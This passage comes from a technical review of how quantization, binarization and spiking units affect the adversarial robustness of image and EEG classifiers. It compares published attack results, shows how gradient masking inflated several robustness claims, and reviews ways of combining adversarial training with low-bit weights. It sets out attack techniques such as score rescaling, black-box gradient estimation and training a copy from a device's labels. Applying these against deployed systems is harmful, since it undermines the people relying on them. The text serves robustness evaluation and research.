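Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, showed that much of the apparent resistance came from vanishing gradients. The gradient that reaches the image is the product of two parts:

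gradient = (p − y) · J

The first part, the error signal, is the difference between the predicted probabilities p and the correct answer y, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second, the Jacobian J, is a table of how much each class score changes with each pixel. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, the error signal is close to zero. If J shrinks signals as they pass back through the layers, the gradient can vanish even when the error signal is well above zero in size.

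Full-precision networks usually start training with weights chosen to keep J well behaved, and researchers assume J stays roughly that way during training. Binary weights end up with a completely different distribution, so the same can't be assumed for binary networks.

Gupta and Ajanthan fix this by multiplying all the class scores by one positive number, β, before computing the loss. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the network's predictions do not change. In the two-class example with a lead of 110, setting β to 0.05 reduces the lead to 5.5 and raises 1 − p from zero to 0.004, which is plenty for an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient.

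The difficulty is in choosing β. A large value makes the network too certain, but a value of zero removes the influence of the pixels altogether, because β multiplies J as well. Gupta and Ajanthan tried two methods:

- **Jacobian scaling** picks β so that J, on average, neither stretches nor shrinks a signal. It then lowers β if necessary to keep the probability of the correct class at least 0.01 below 1. With ten classes whose highest and lowest scores are 110 apart, any β below about 0.062 guarantees this.
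- **Hessian scaling** searches for the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image. A gradient that is stuck at zero cannot be sensitive, so the search avoids both extremes.

They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 20 PGD steps at 8/255. The last column uses Jacobian scaling and a single random start:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
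| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

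The fully binary VGG-16 had practically no robustness, yet without any adversarial training it seemed more robust than any adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on record. Restarting the attack twenty times exposed only part of the problem, and changing one number in the loss helped the attacker far more.

Tests of the binary ResNet-18s showed some of the usual warning signs. More PGD steps did not make the attack more successful, and attacks transferred from a full-precision network worked better than white-box ones. However, a larger perturbation budget did increase the attack's success, as it should in a sound test. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this to PGD's random starting point, which moves the image further as the budget grows even if the gradient is useless.

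Two attacks from AutoAttack would have exposed most of these failures, but not all. On the ResNet-18 with binary weights, APGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 0.00%, and Square Attack reduced it to 0.41%. When the activations were also binary, accuracy was 6.32% under APGD and 21.45% under Square Attack. The DLR loss corrects for oversized scores but cannot fix a poor gradient through the binary activations.

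In contrast, rescaling had little effect on adversarially trained networks. Accuracy under attack fell only from 48.73% to 47.17% for a full-precision ResNet-18, and from 41.34% to 40.67% for one with binary weights. Across three methods of making the weights binary, accuracy under the strongest attack was between 39% and 42%. The binary networks' robustness was therefore mostly real, though lower than at full precision. A fixed β of 0.1 would have been misleading, because it weakened PGD and left the full-precision network with 61.27% accuracy.

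Low precision does not always hide the gradient. ImageNet networks with binary weights usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors to preserve accuracy. Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in these networks, and ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks fooled them completely.

### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks have a similar problem. Their units, which imitate nerve cells, either spike or don't, so their activations are also binary. Researchers get a gradient through the spikes by using a surrogate, a smooth curve that replaces the jump on the backward pass, as in BPDA.

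A steeper curve matches the jump more closely, but its slope is almost zero except near the threshold, so it gives a useful gradient over a narrower range. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the curve during the attack to suit the values that reach each unit. It also uses a version of PGD that adapts its step size, which works better with imprecise gradients.

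The new attack succeeded much more often across several kinds of spiking network and several kinds of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had significantly overestimated these networks' robustness. A stand-in gradient therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable test, because it can still vanish if it is badly shaped.

### Two defences without an adequate test

Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, combined adversarial training with 1- to 3-bit activations. In the main version of their defence, the network also learns the thresholds between the activation levels. They tested it with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, transfer attacks from two other networks, and ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from changes in the output. They don't report a BPDA attack designed for the rounding.

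On CIFAR-10, their 2-bit network scored 79.83% under seven-step PGD, compared with 48.70% for the full-precision version. That would beat today's record of about 75% with a mid-sized network and no extra data. Several of their other results suggest gradient masking:

| Attack | Full precision | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, white-box (accuracy) | 48.70% | 79.83% | 77.62% |
| FGSM, white-box (accuracy) | 58.16% | 76.37% | 76.09% |
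| Transfer from a VGG-16 (accuracy) | not reported | 60.46% | 49.18% |
| ZOO (attack success) | 81.75% | 0% | 0% |

The one-step attack did more damage to the quantized networks than PGD did, and the transfer attack did much more. Rakin and colleagues say ZOO failed because quantization prevents it from estimating the gradient. They count this as a success for the defence, but it shows only that the attack did not work.

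The transfer results show that robust accuracy is at most about 60% for the 2-bit network and at most 49% for the 1-bit network. The 1-bit limit is already no higher than the full-precision network's score under PGD, and a sound white-box attack would probably lower both limits.

Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *QuSecNets*, put the rounding at the input and used a smooth version of it, so that the network could learn the thresholds by ordinary backpropagation. With two levels, each pixel x passes through

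1 / (1 + e^(−z(x − t)))

where t is the threshold and z sets the steepness. They used z = 50 for fixed thresholds and z = 5 for learned ones.

In theory, this function's gradient is never zero, but at z = 50 it is often useless in practice. With a threshold of 0.5, the gradient is 12.5 at the threshold and less than a billionth for a black pixel. For a white pixel, it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. At z = 5 the gradient is usable, but the function barely quantizes its input. Raising a black pixel by 0.3 increases its output from 0.08 to 0.27, so much of the perturbation remains.

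Khalid and colleagues tested the defence with FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack, an attack that changes a few pixels strongly, and FGSM examples transferred from a substitute network. They report no results for PGD or BPDA. Accuracy against the attacks they tested rose by 50 to 96 percentage points on MNIST and by 10 to 50 on CIFAR-10. Under white-box FGSM on MNIST, for example, fixed thresholds raised accuracy from 1.48% to 97.51%.

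Some of the MNIST gain may be real, because Chen and colleagues' two-level rounding also held up fairly well on MNIST against PGD with a stand-in gradient. The CIFAR-10 gains are much harder to believe, because rounding helped far less when Chen and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, even at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget.

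## Are quantized networks harder to fool under sound tests?

Quantizing a network without robust training gives little or no protection against an attacker who can compute useful gradients for it. Quantization does interfere with attacks that rely on very small changes and attacks built on a different copy of the network. Studies that used mainly these attacks found quantized networks more robust, while studies that avoided them found almost no difference.

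### Binary and low-bit networks

*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) claimed that networks with weights and activations of −1 or 1 had useful robustness. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) objected that the evidence came only from MNIST, where rounding works unusually well, and that the networks rounded at random, which can make an attacker's gradients unreliable.

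Bernhard and colleagues trained their own networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 1 to 4 bits. In one series they quantized only the weights, and in the other the activations too, leaving the first and last layers at full precision. The bounded attacks had a budget of about 8/255. These are some of the CIFAR-10 accuracies:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
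| Full precision | 89% | 12% | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1-bit weights only | 88% | 11% | 7% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 88% | 18% | 6% | 5% | 0% | 73% |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 87% | 19% | 6% | 6% | 0% | 83% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79% | 66% | 66% | 11% | 16% | 56% |

Quantizing only the weights made no difference, even at 1 bit. Such a network still responds smoothly to changes in the image, so every attack works as usual.

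With quantized activations, SPSA and ZOO give very different results in the last two columns, although both estimate gradients from the network's outputs. ZOO moves one pixel up and down by a tiny amount h and divides the difference in output by 2h. The estimate is zero if no activation changes level, but can be enormous if one does. For example, a jump of 0.05 in the output with h = 0.0001 gives a slope of 250. SPSA changes all the pixels at once in random directions, which works better on a function with many steps. It fooled the 2-bit network on every image, so the network's 83% accuracy under ZOO is an artefact of gradient masking.

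FGSM is also unreliable here. These 2-bit and 4-bit networks did slightly better on it than the full-precision one, whereas Lin and colleagues' quantized networks did at least 9.1 points worse.

The fully binary networks are harder to judge. SPSA left 16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 40% on SVHN, compared with 0% and 1% at full precision. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget, succeeded on most images but needed larger changes, with an average L2 size of 0.78 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.58 at full precision. The binary networks may be slightly more robust, or their loss may just be hard for the attacks to optimize. The second seems more likely, because Gupta and Ajanthan later restored the gradients of binary networks and reduced their accuracy to almost zero.

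### Eight-bit networks on microcontrollers

Most quantized networks in use are 8-bit rather than one- or two-bit. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested networks small enough for microcontrollers, the cheap low-power chips in sensors and household devices. One network classified CIFAR-10 images, one detected people in Visual Wake Words images, and one identified diseases of coffee plants. Quantizing the weights and activations to 16 or 8 bits after training lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

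They used ten attacks. Six need gradients, two need class probabilities, and two need only the predicted label. Costa and Pinto considered it impossible to compute exact gradients for the quantized networks, because the software they used, TensorFlow Lite Micro, varies the number format within each layer. They therefore ran the six gradient attacks on the full-precision network and transferred the results. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for five of these attacks, with the average change per altered colour value worked out from their published distances:

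| Attack | Average change | Full precision | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.16/255 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0.25/255 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.27/255 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 0.78/255 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 1.11/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

The 8-bit network resisted the first three attacks well but barely resisted the last two, mostly because the attacks differ in how much they change the image. If an 8-bit network's input levels are 1/255 apart, like those of an ordinary image file, rounding the input erases any change smaller than half a level. Most of the changes made by the first three attacks are that small. Saving the altered image as an ordinary file would erase them too, even if the target were a full-precision network. AutoAttack's changes were about a tenth of the usual 8/255 budget,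 but they were large enough to survive the rounding.

This doesn't explain the 16-bit results, since 16-bit levels are fine enough to keep very small changes. The first three attacks search for the smallest change that fools the full-precision network, so they tend to stop just past its decision boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary is enough to make them fail. Suppose a network's score is 0.34a + 0.26b − 0.5, and both inputs are 1. The score is 0.10, and lowering a to 0.7 brings it to −0.002, which changes the label. If quantization rounds both weights to 0.3, the same change leaves a score of +0.01 and the attack fails. Lowering a to 0.6 fools both versions.

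Costa and Pinto also ran the other four attacks on the quantized networks directly. On CIFAR-10 they obtained these accuracies, with Square Attack tested under two distance limits:

| Attack | Full precision, direct | 8 bits, direct | 8 bits, transferred from full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
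| Boundary Attack | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

ZOO and Square Attack worked better when run on the full-precision copy and transferred to the 8-bit network than when run on the 8-bit network directly. This is a sign of gradient masking. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients from small differences in the output, 88% of the entries were zero at 8 bits, compared with 70% at full precision. ZOO left the 8-bit network's images unchanged. Square Attack keeps a random change only if it makes the output worse, so it can also stall when the output stays the same.

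Boundary Attack and GeoDA, which need only the network's predicted label, fooled the 8-bit network about as often as the full-precision one but needed larger changes to the images. Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. It ended at an average L2 distance of 1.38 from the original on the 8-bit network and 0.19 on the full-precision one. Costa and Pinto concluded that quantization moves the decision boundary further from the images, which makes 8-bit networks generally more robust.

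Their AutoAttack results contradict this. With an average L2 change of only 0.17 before rounding, AutoAttack fooled the 8-bit network on almost nine in ten of the images it normally gets right, so the boundary usually can't be anywhere near 1.38 away. Boundary Attack more likely got stuck on the steps and stopped too early.

### Which defences survived quantization

Costa and Pinto next tested six defences. For the four that change how the network is trained, they trained at full precision and quantized the network afterwards. Ordinary PGD adversarial training and Sinkhorn adversarial training worked best. The Sinkhorn variant uses a different loss to bring the network's outputs on clean and attacked images closer together. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised the average L2 change DeepFool needed to fool the network from 0.08 to 0.42. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.3% at full precision and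 73.2% at 8 bits, though the attack was still limited to very small changes. Clean accuracy was about 82% at every precision.

The other two training methods did much less:

- **Ensemble adversarial training** uses adversarial examples made on other networks. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack was only 5.3% at full precision and 8.2% at 8 bits.
- **Defensive distillation** trains a second network on the softened class probabilities of a first. The 8-bit version kept 65.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the L-infinity Carlini–Wagner attack cut this to 5.0% with changes no larger than those it made to an undefended network's images. The AutoAttack score is probably another case of masking.

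According to Costa and Pinto, every defence that worked at full precision also worked after quantization, but a defence that seemed to work at 8 bits could fail at full precision. Under the L2 version of Square Attack, for example, a network defended by distillation had 80% accuracy at 8 bits but 50% at full precision. Much of that difference probably arises because rounding hinders the attack.

The adversarially trained 8-bit network was 43.4% accurate on transferred DeepFool examples, compared with 78.4% for the undefended one. DeepFool had to make larger changes to fool the adversarially trained full-precision network, and these changes survived the rounding, so the lower accuracy is not a failure of adversarial training.

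The last two defences, feature squeezing and PixelDefend, clean up the image before classification. PixelDefend uses a generative network to redraw it to look more like the training data. Both removed small perturbations well but large ones badly. However, Costa and Pinto tested them only on adversarial examples made against undefended networks. Feature squeezing had already failed against attackers who knew about it, so these results are no reason to trust either defence.

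### Attacking a simulation of the 8-bit network

An attacker with the weights can get around the missing gradients by simulating the quantized network in ordinary software and using straight-through gradients. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, did this for networks that read brain signals. The networks take electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) and predict which of four movements a person is imagining. Rehman and Shafique trained two designs, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, on data from nine people, with three random seeds for each. They quantized both designs to 8 bits after training, and also tried quantization-aware training on EEGNet. Their PGD attack used 20 steps and five restarts, with a budget of 0.005 on the standardized signal:

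| Network | Precision | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | Full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| EEGNet | 8 bits, quantized after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| EEGNet | 8 bits, quantization-aware training | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| ShallowConvNet | Full precision | 57.73% | 42.39% |
| ShallowConvNet | 8 bits, quantized after training | 57.60% | 42.08% |

Quantization changed accuracy under attack by about 0.3 points at most, and always downwards. Rehman and Shafique also measured how well attacks transferred:

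transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under the transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under a direct attack)

An efficiency of 1 means that the transferred attack lowers accuracy as much as a direct one. Adversarial examples made on the full-precision network left the 8-bit EEGNet with 22.78% accuracy, so the efficiency was (57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994. From the 8-bit network to the full-precision one, it was 0.997. Removing half of the network's weights, another way to compress it, reduced transfer more, with efficiencies of 0.963 and 0.928.

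The researchers also ran the quantized networks on a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin Nano, because a simulation could differ from the real device. Its predictions matched the simulation's on 95–98% of clean and attacked inputs. The device kept some operations at full precision, so this wasn't a purely 8-bit test. The study also covers only one dataset and two small networks. Still, its comparison is much fairer than Costa and Pinto's, because the same attack had usable gradients at every precision.

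### Training a copy from the device's answers

An attacker may have only the device, without the weights. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, tested an attack for this case in two stages:

1. Feed the device 50,000 images, record the label it gives each one, and train an ordinary full-precision network on those labels.
2. Run FGSM or PGD on this copy at 8/255, then show the altered images to the device.

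The copy doesn't need the same design as the target. For CIFAR-10, Huckelberry and colleagues used larger networks already trained on ImageNet, which agreed with the 8-bit target on about 83% of images. PGD attacks built on these copies lowered the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. On the person-detection task, where the copies were less accurate, the best attack lowered accuracy only from 86.1% to 73.4%.

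Huckelberry and colleagues argue that quantized hardware needs its own kind of attack, because theirs did far better than ZOO or Square Attack against 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks but worse than both at full precision. Their own figures show that the attack itself hardly depends on precision:

| Task | Attack | Points lost at 8 bits | Points lost at full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 47.3 | 44.6 |
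| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Person detection | PGD | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Person detection | FGSM | 12.7 | 11.0 |

The difference comes from ZOO and Square Attack, which rounding disrupts. The comparison is also uneven, because Huckelberry and colleagues took the rival figures from Costa and Pinto, whose L-infinity Square Attack had a budget of about 0.01, a third of the budget Huckelberry and colleagues used. Robustness tests should avoid attacks that depend on tiny differences in a rounded output. These results give little evidence of a weakness specific to quantized hardware.

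The attack is practical, though. By their estimate, collecting the labels for CIFAR-10 takes between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller, whereas Square Attack would need at least 9.3 hours on the fastest one. The attacker can then use the copy to generate any number of adversarial examples without further queries. The setup favours the attacker by assuming access to the target's own training set, which supplied the 50,000 images.

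### Why attacks transfer badly between precisions

Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between full-precision and low-bit networks, and between networks with different bit widths. They gave two explanations. First, quantized values move in steps, so a change that matters in one network may leave an activation at the same level in another, or push it to a different one. Second, the networks' gradients point in different directions. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if their directions agree and 0 if they are at right angles, and it was close to 0 for networks of different precisions.

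Later measurements disagree about how much of this comes from quantization:

- Rehman and Shafique found cosines of 0.996 to 0.998 between full-precision and 8-bit EEG networks.
- Costa and Pinto reported 0.99 for the coffee network but 0.00 for the other two, even at 16 bits.
- Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found low values for PGD at every reduced precision they tried, down to 0.08 at 2 bits.

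The 0.00 at 16 bits is hard to believe. Rounding to 16 bits barely changes the weights, and Costa and Pinto's PGD examples fooled the full-precision and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks equally well, which would be very odd if the gradients had nothing in common. Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate network for each bit width, whereas the EEG networks were all derived from the same full-precision weights. Separately trained networks can have quite different gradients even at the same precision, so training probably matters as much as rounding in Bernhard and colleagues' networks.

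### How attackers recover the lost transfer

The simplest way to make an attack transfer better is to push the input further past the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for how confident the network must be in its wrong answer. When Bernhard and colleagues raised it, the attack transferred better but made larger changes to the input. This didn't work for fully binary networks.

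Another is to build the attack on a low-precision copy. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, tested this on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, four times RobustBench's. The table shows how often the attack fooled a ResNet-18 at different precisions:

| Network used to build the attack | 32-bit target | 8-bit target | 4-bit target | 2-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32 bits | 100.0% | 99.0% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
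| ResNet-18, 2 bits | 91.8% | 92.1% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-34, 32 bits | 89.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-34, 2 bits | 91.9% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 95.3% |

When the attacker's copy had the same design as the target, a mismatch in precision lowered the attack's success rate by only one point at 8 bits and 15 points at 2 bits. When the designs differed, which is more realistic, examples made on a 2-bit ResNet-34 fooled every target more often than those made on the full-precision version. In the reverse test, examples made on a 2-bit ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-34s more often on average than those made on the 32-bit version (83.0% against 79.2%), but slightly less often when the target had 32 or 8 bits.

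Yang and colleagues then trained a copy to work at several precisions at once by fine-tuning a quantized network for one epoch on the sum of its losses at different bit widths. During the attack, the network again switches between bit widths, so the perturbation can't depend on the levels of just one. With a ResNet-34 copy, this raised the success rate against quantized ImageNet networks by 2.6 to 31.1 percentage points over the best earlier attack. The attack also worked better against full-precision networks, including adversarially trained ones.

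An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can use a patch, a small area of the image with a strong, visible pattern. Rounding can't remove changes that span many levels. Guesmi and colleagues made 6 × 6 pixel patches using full-precision CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on quantized versions. For a ResNet-20, the attack's success rate fell from 87.2% at 32 bits to 83.7% at 8 bits and 74.2% at 2 bits. Moving or rotating the patch made little difference. The patch still produced strong activations in the first layers of the 2-bit network.

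Patches lost much more of their effect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Their success rate against an Inception-v3 fell from 89.1% at 32 bits to 60.1% at 8 bits and 50.7% at 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues say quantization fails to disrupt the attack efficiently. That is fair for CIFAR-10 but understates the 29-point drop at 8 bits on ImageNet. However, all of these patches were made on full-precision networks, and an attacker who made the patch on the quantized network would probably do better.

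### How much of the benefit is only inconvenience

At 8 bits, nearly all of the apparent gain in robustness seems to be an artefact of the tests. Quantization gives no measurable benefit when the attacker has gradients from a faithful simulation, as in the EEG study. Attacks built on a full-precision copy of the same network also lose very little of their effect, provided the changes are large enough to survive rounding. The large gains in Costa and Pinto's study came from perturbations smaller than half a colour level, or from attacks that the rounding had stalled. At 8/255, an attacker without the weights can train a copy from the device's labels with a few hours of queries.

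At 1 to 4 bits, attacks built on a copy of the network at a different precision become less effective, but an attacker can still avoid this problem by attacking the quantized network directly. Quantizing only the weights doesn't weaken these direct attacks. Quantizing activations blocks some attacks, but SPSA, which doesn't need the weights, still fooled Bernhard and colleagues' 2-bit to 4-bit CIFAR-10 networks on every image. Fully binary networks were the only ones in that study that might have been harder to fool, and they had lost ten percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

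Bernhard and colleagues tried to use the obstacle as a defence by running a full-precision network alongside four quantized ones and answering only when enough of them agreed. On CIFAR-10, where four of the five had to agree, the system answered on 87% of clean images and was right on 90% of those. It rejected or correctly classified 60% of Carlini–Wagner examples made on the full-precision network, but only 44% of those made with iterated FGSM. On SVHN, where all five had to agree, it rejected or correctly classified at least 80% of both. They acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the network.

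## Can adversarial training and quantization be combined?

A developer can usually quantize an adversarially trained network to between 4 and 8 bits and keep most of its robustness. With fewer bits, how much robustness remains depends heavily on where the quantization levels are placed. At any precision, further training on ordinary images can eliminate the robustness. Some researchers have tried to make adversarially trained networks more robust by switching precision at random or adding coarse rounding, but stronger attacks reduce or eliminate these gains.

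### Three-bit weights

Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, found that adversarially trained networks tolerate coarse weights worse than ordinary ones. They rounded the weights of trained networks to 3 bits, using evenly spaced levels, and left the activations at full precision. They also tested feedback learning, which retrains an ordinary network on examples chosen to push the decision boundary further from the data. The arrows show the effect of rounding:

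| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.17% → 98.97% | 4.38% → 2.63% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.40% → 42.69% | 97.77% → 33.78% |
| MNIST | Feedback learning | 99.17% → 98.99% | 39.92% → 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.00% → 47.92% | 2.20% → 11.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.27% → 19.84% | 66.80% → 17.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feedback learning | 93.77% → 90.14% | 4.00% → 5.90% |

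On MNIST, rounding lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 0.2 points and the adversarially trained network's by 55.7 points. On CIFAR-10, it sharply reduced both networks' accuracy and left the adversarially trained network with less than half the accuracy of the ordinary one.

Song and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training moves the decision boundary to cope with changes to the input, without leaving a margin for changes to the weights. They measured how much the rounding error in a layer's weights could amplify a signal. In the last layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, this factor was above 2 for the adversarially trained network and lower for the other two.

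Their remedy combined feedback learning with a curved mapping of the weights in the last few layers, which they describe as gradient masking. The resulting 3-bit CIFAR-10 network scored 86.90% under PGD, far above any credible record. The same mapping gave an ordinary full-precision network 95.3% accuracy under an iterated attack, slightly more than its 94.05% on clean images. These scores are almost no evidence of robustness, although feedback learning does seem to help a network tolerate rounding.

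### Choosing the levels layer by layer

Evenly spaced quantization levels may be a poor fit for adversarially trained weights. Adversarial training can concentrate a network's weight on a few inputs, as it did in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Suppose a layer's largest weights are −4 and 4, and many of the other weights it relies on are about 0.7. Eight evenly spaced levels over that range are 1.14 apart. If zero is one of them, a weight of 0.7 becomes 1.14, and every weight between −0.57 and 0.57 becomes zero. Logarithmic levels, such as ±0.5, ±1, ±2 and ±4, are closer together near zero, where most weights usually lie.

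Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, tried both kinds of level and then let each layer have its own setting. Their method works on a network that has already had adversarial training:

1. Start a layer at 1 bit.
2. Calculate the largest factor by which the rounded weights can stretch a signal, and the same factor for the rounding error alone.
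3. Add a bit and repeat until both factors are small enough. The first may exceed that of the original weights by at most 10%. The limit for the second is 0.3, or 1.5 in layers whose original factor is 3 or more.
4. Do this with even and logarithmic levels, and keep whichever gives the smaller error.

The calculation needs no images and no retraining. Song and colleagues chose the limits by experiment and do not justify them theoretically. The results for adversarially trained networks, with white-box PGD, were:

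| Weights | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.4% | 94.4% | 87.3% | 46.8% |
| 3 bits, even levels | 42.7% | 40.2% | 19.8% | 17.7% |
| 3 bits, logarithmic levels | 93.5% | 81.6% | 33.9% | 28.5% |
| Chosen for each layer | 94.3% | 82.4% | 81.8% | 48.6% |

On MNIST, logarithmic levels alone recovered most of the lost accuracy at the same bit width, so the 3-bit width was not the main problem. On CIFAR-10, choosing the bit width for each layer mattered much more. The method gave 4 bits to the first two layers and the last, 2 bits to nine layers in between, and 3 bits to the other 20. This averages 2.8 bits per layer, slightly fewer than in the uniform version that failed.

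Song and colleagues say that the method restores robustness to the full-precision level. It did so for the CIFAR-10 network under PGD, and gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result, because rounding only the weights leaves an attacker's gradients intact. But that network lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy, and the MNIST network lost 12 points of accuracy under PGD.

### When to train adversarially

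A developer who quantizes a network also has to decide whether adversarial training comes before the rounding, during it, or both. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, compared the options on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, a small network, giving weights and activations the same number of bits. Each cell below shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

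| Starting weights | Quantization | 4 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | After training | 76.16% / 47.84% | 76.95% / 46.58% | 77.06% / 46.43% |
| Adversarially trained | During ordinary training | 88.95% / 0.10% | 90.48% / 0.03% | 90.93% / 0.00% |
| Adversarially trained | During adversarial training | 76.18% / 48.48% | 77.41% / 47.36% | 77.46% / 46.34% |
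| Random | During adversarial training | 72.17% / 45.83% | 74.41% / 46.79% | 76.30% / 46.83% |
| Ordinarily trained | During adversarial training | 64.95% / 50.29% | 67.23% / 36.89% | 70.65% / 41.25% |

Quantization-aware training usually fine-tunes the network on ordinary images. In the second row, 60 epochs of this destroyed the robustness completely. The same thing happened at full precision, so the fine-tuning caused the loss rather than the rounding. Clean accuracy rose by about 12 points at 4 bits, so a developer who checked only that figure would think the quantization had gone very well.

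Starting from a robust network and keeping the training adversarial avoids this problem, but simply rounding the robust network did almost as well. At 4 bits the two differ by 0.02 points in clean accuracy and 0.64 points under PGD. Fine-tuning an ordinary network adversarially gave much lower clean accuracy. It scored 50.29% under PGD at 4 bits, which is hard to reconcile with its roughly 37% at 6 and 8 bits.

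None of the robust networks in the table worked at 2 bits, because either training failed to converge or rounding broke the network. Song and colleagues had serious trouble at 3 bits, whereas Li and colleagues had little at 4. The extra bit probably helped, and Li and colleagues' rounding method may have helped too. It places more levels where a layer's values are densest, which addresses the weakness of evenly spaced levels.

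Quantizing after training also takes less computation. Li and colleagues put the extra time for seven-step adversarial training at seven times the ordinary training time. At eight backward passes per update, adversarial fine-tuning for 60 epochs takes 480 backward passes per image, and adversarial training from scratch for 200 epochs takes 1,600. Post-training quantization needs no backward passes once the robust full-precision network has been trained.

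Li and colleagues also tried a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, in which the quantized network is trained to imitate a robust full-precision one without generating adversarial examples. When it started from robust weights, the quantized network reached 76.72% clean accuracy and 48.16% under PGD at 8 bits, and 74.40% and 45.10% at 4 bits. With only 1% of the training images, the 8-bit network still reached 77.85% clean accuracy and 45.65% under PGD.

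However, imitation did not create much robustness by itself. At 8 bits, a student that started from random weights reached 34.75% accuracy under PGD, and one that started from an ordinary network reached 18.52%. Simple rounding gave better results at 4 bits, so these experiments provide only weak support for imitation. Imitation may be more useful for networks that rounding damages.

Li and colleagues write that robustness falls as the bit width decreases when they quantize after training, but their figures rise slightly, from 46.43% at full precision to 47.84% at 4 bits. These differences are too small to show a trend in either direction, and rounded activations can hinder PGD, which makes a network look more robust than it is. Gupta and Ajanthan's attacks on binary networks suggest that this overstatement is modest after adversarial training, since rescaling the scores lowered accuracy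 by only a point or two. AutoAttack results would be more convincing, but the RobustBench leaderboard has none for quantized networks. The two entries it marks as compressed are networks with some weights removed.

The experiments help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether fewer bits make a network more robust. Some had used adversarial training and some had not, and their attacks differed in strength. Under a PGD attack with a budget of only 1/255, reducing an ordinary network's activations to 2 bits raised accuracy by 33.47 points, and reducing its weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.31 points. At 8/255, the ordinary networks failed at every bit width.

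### Changing precision at random

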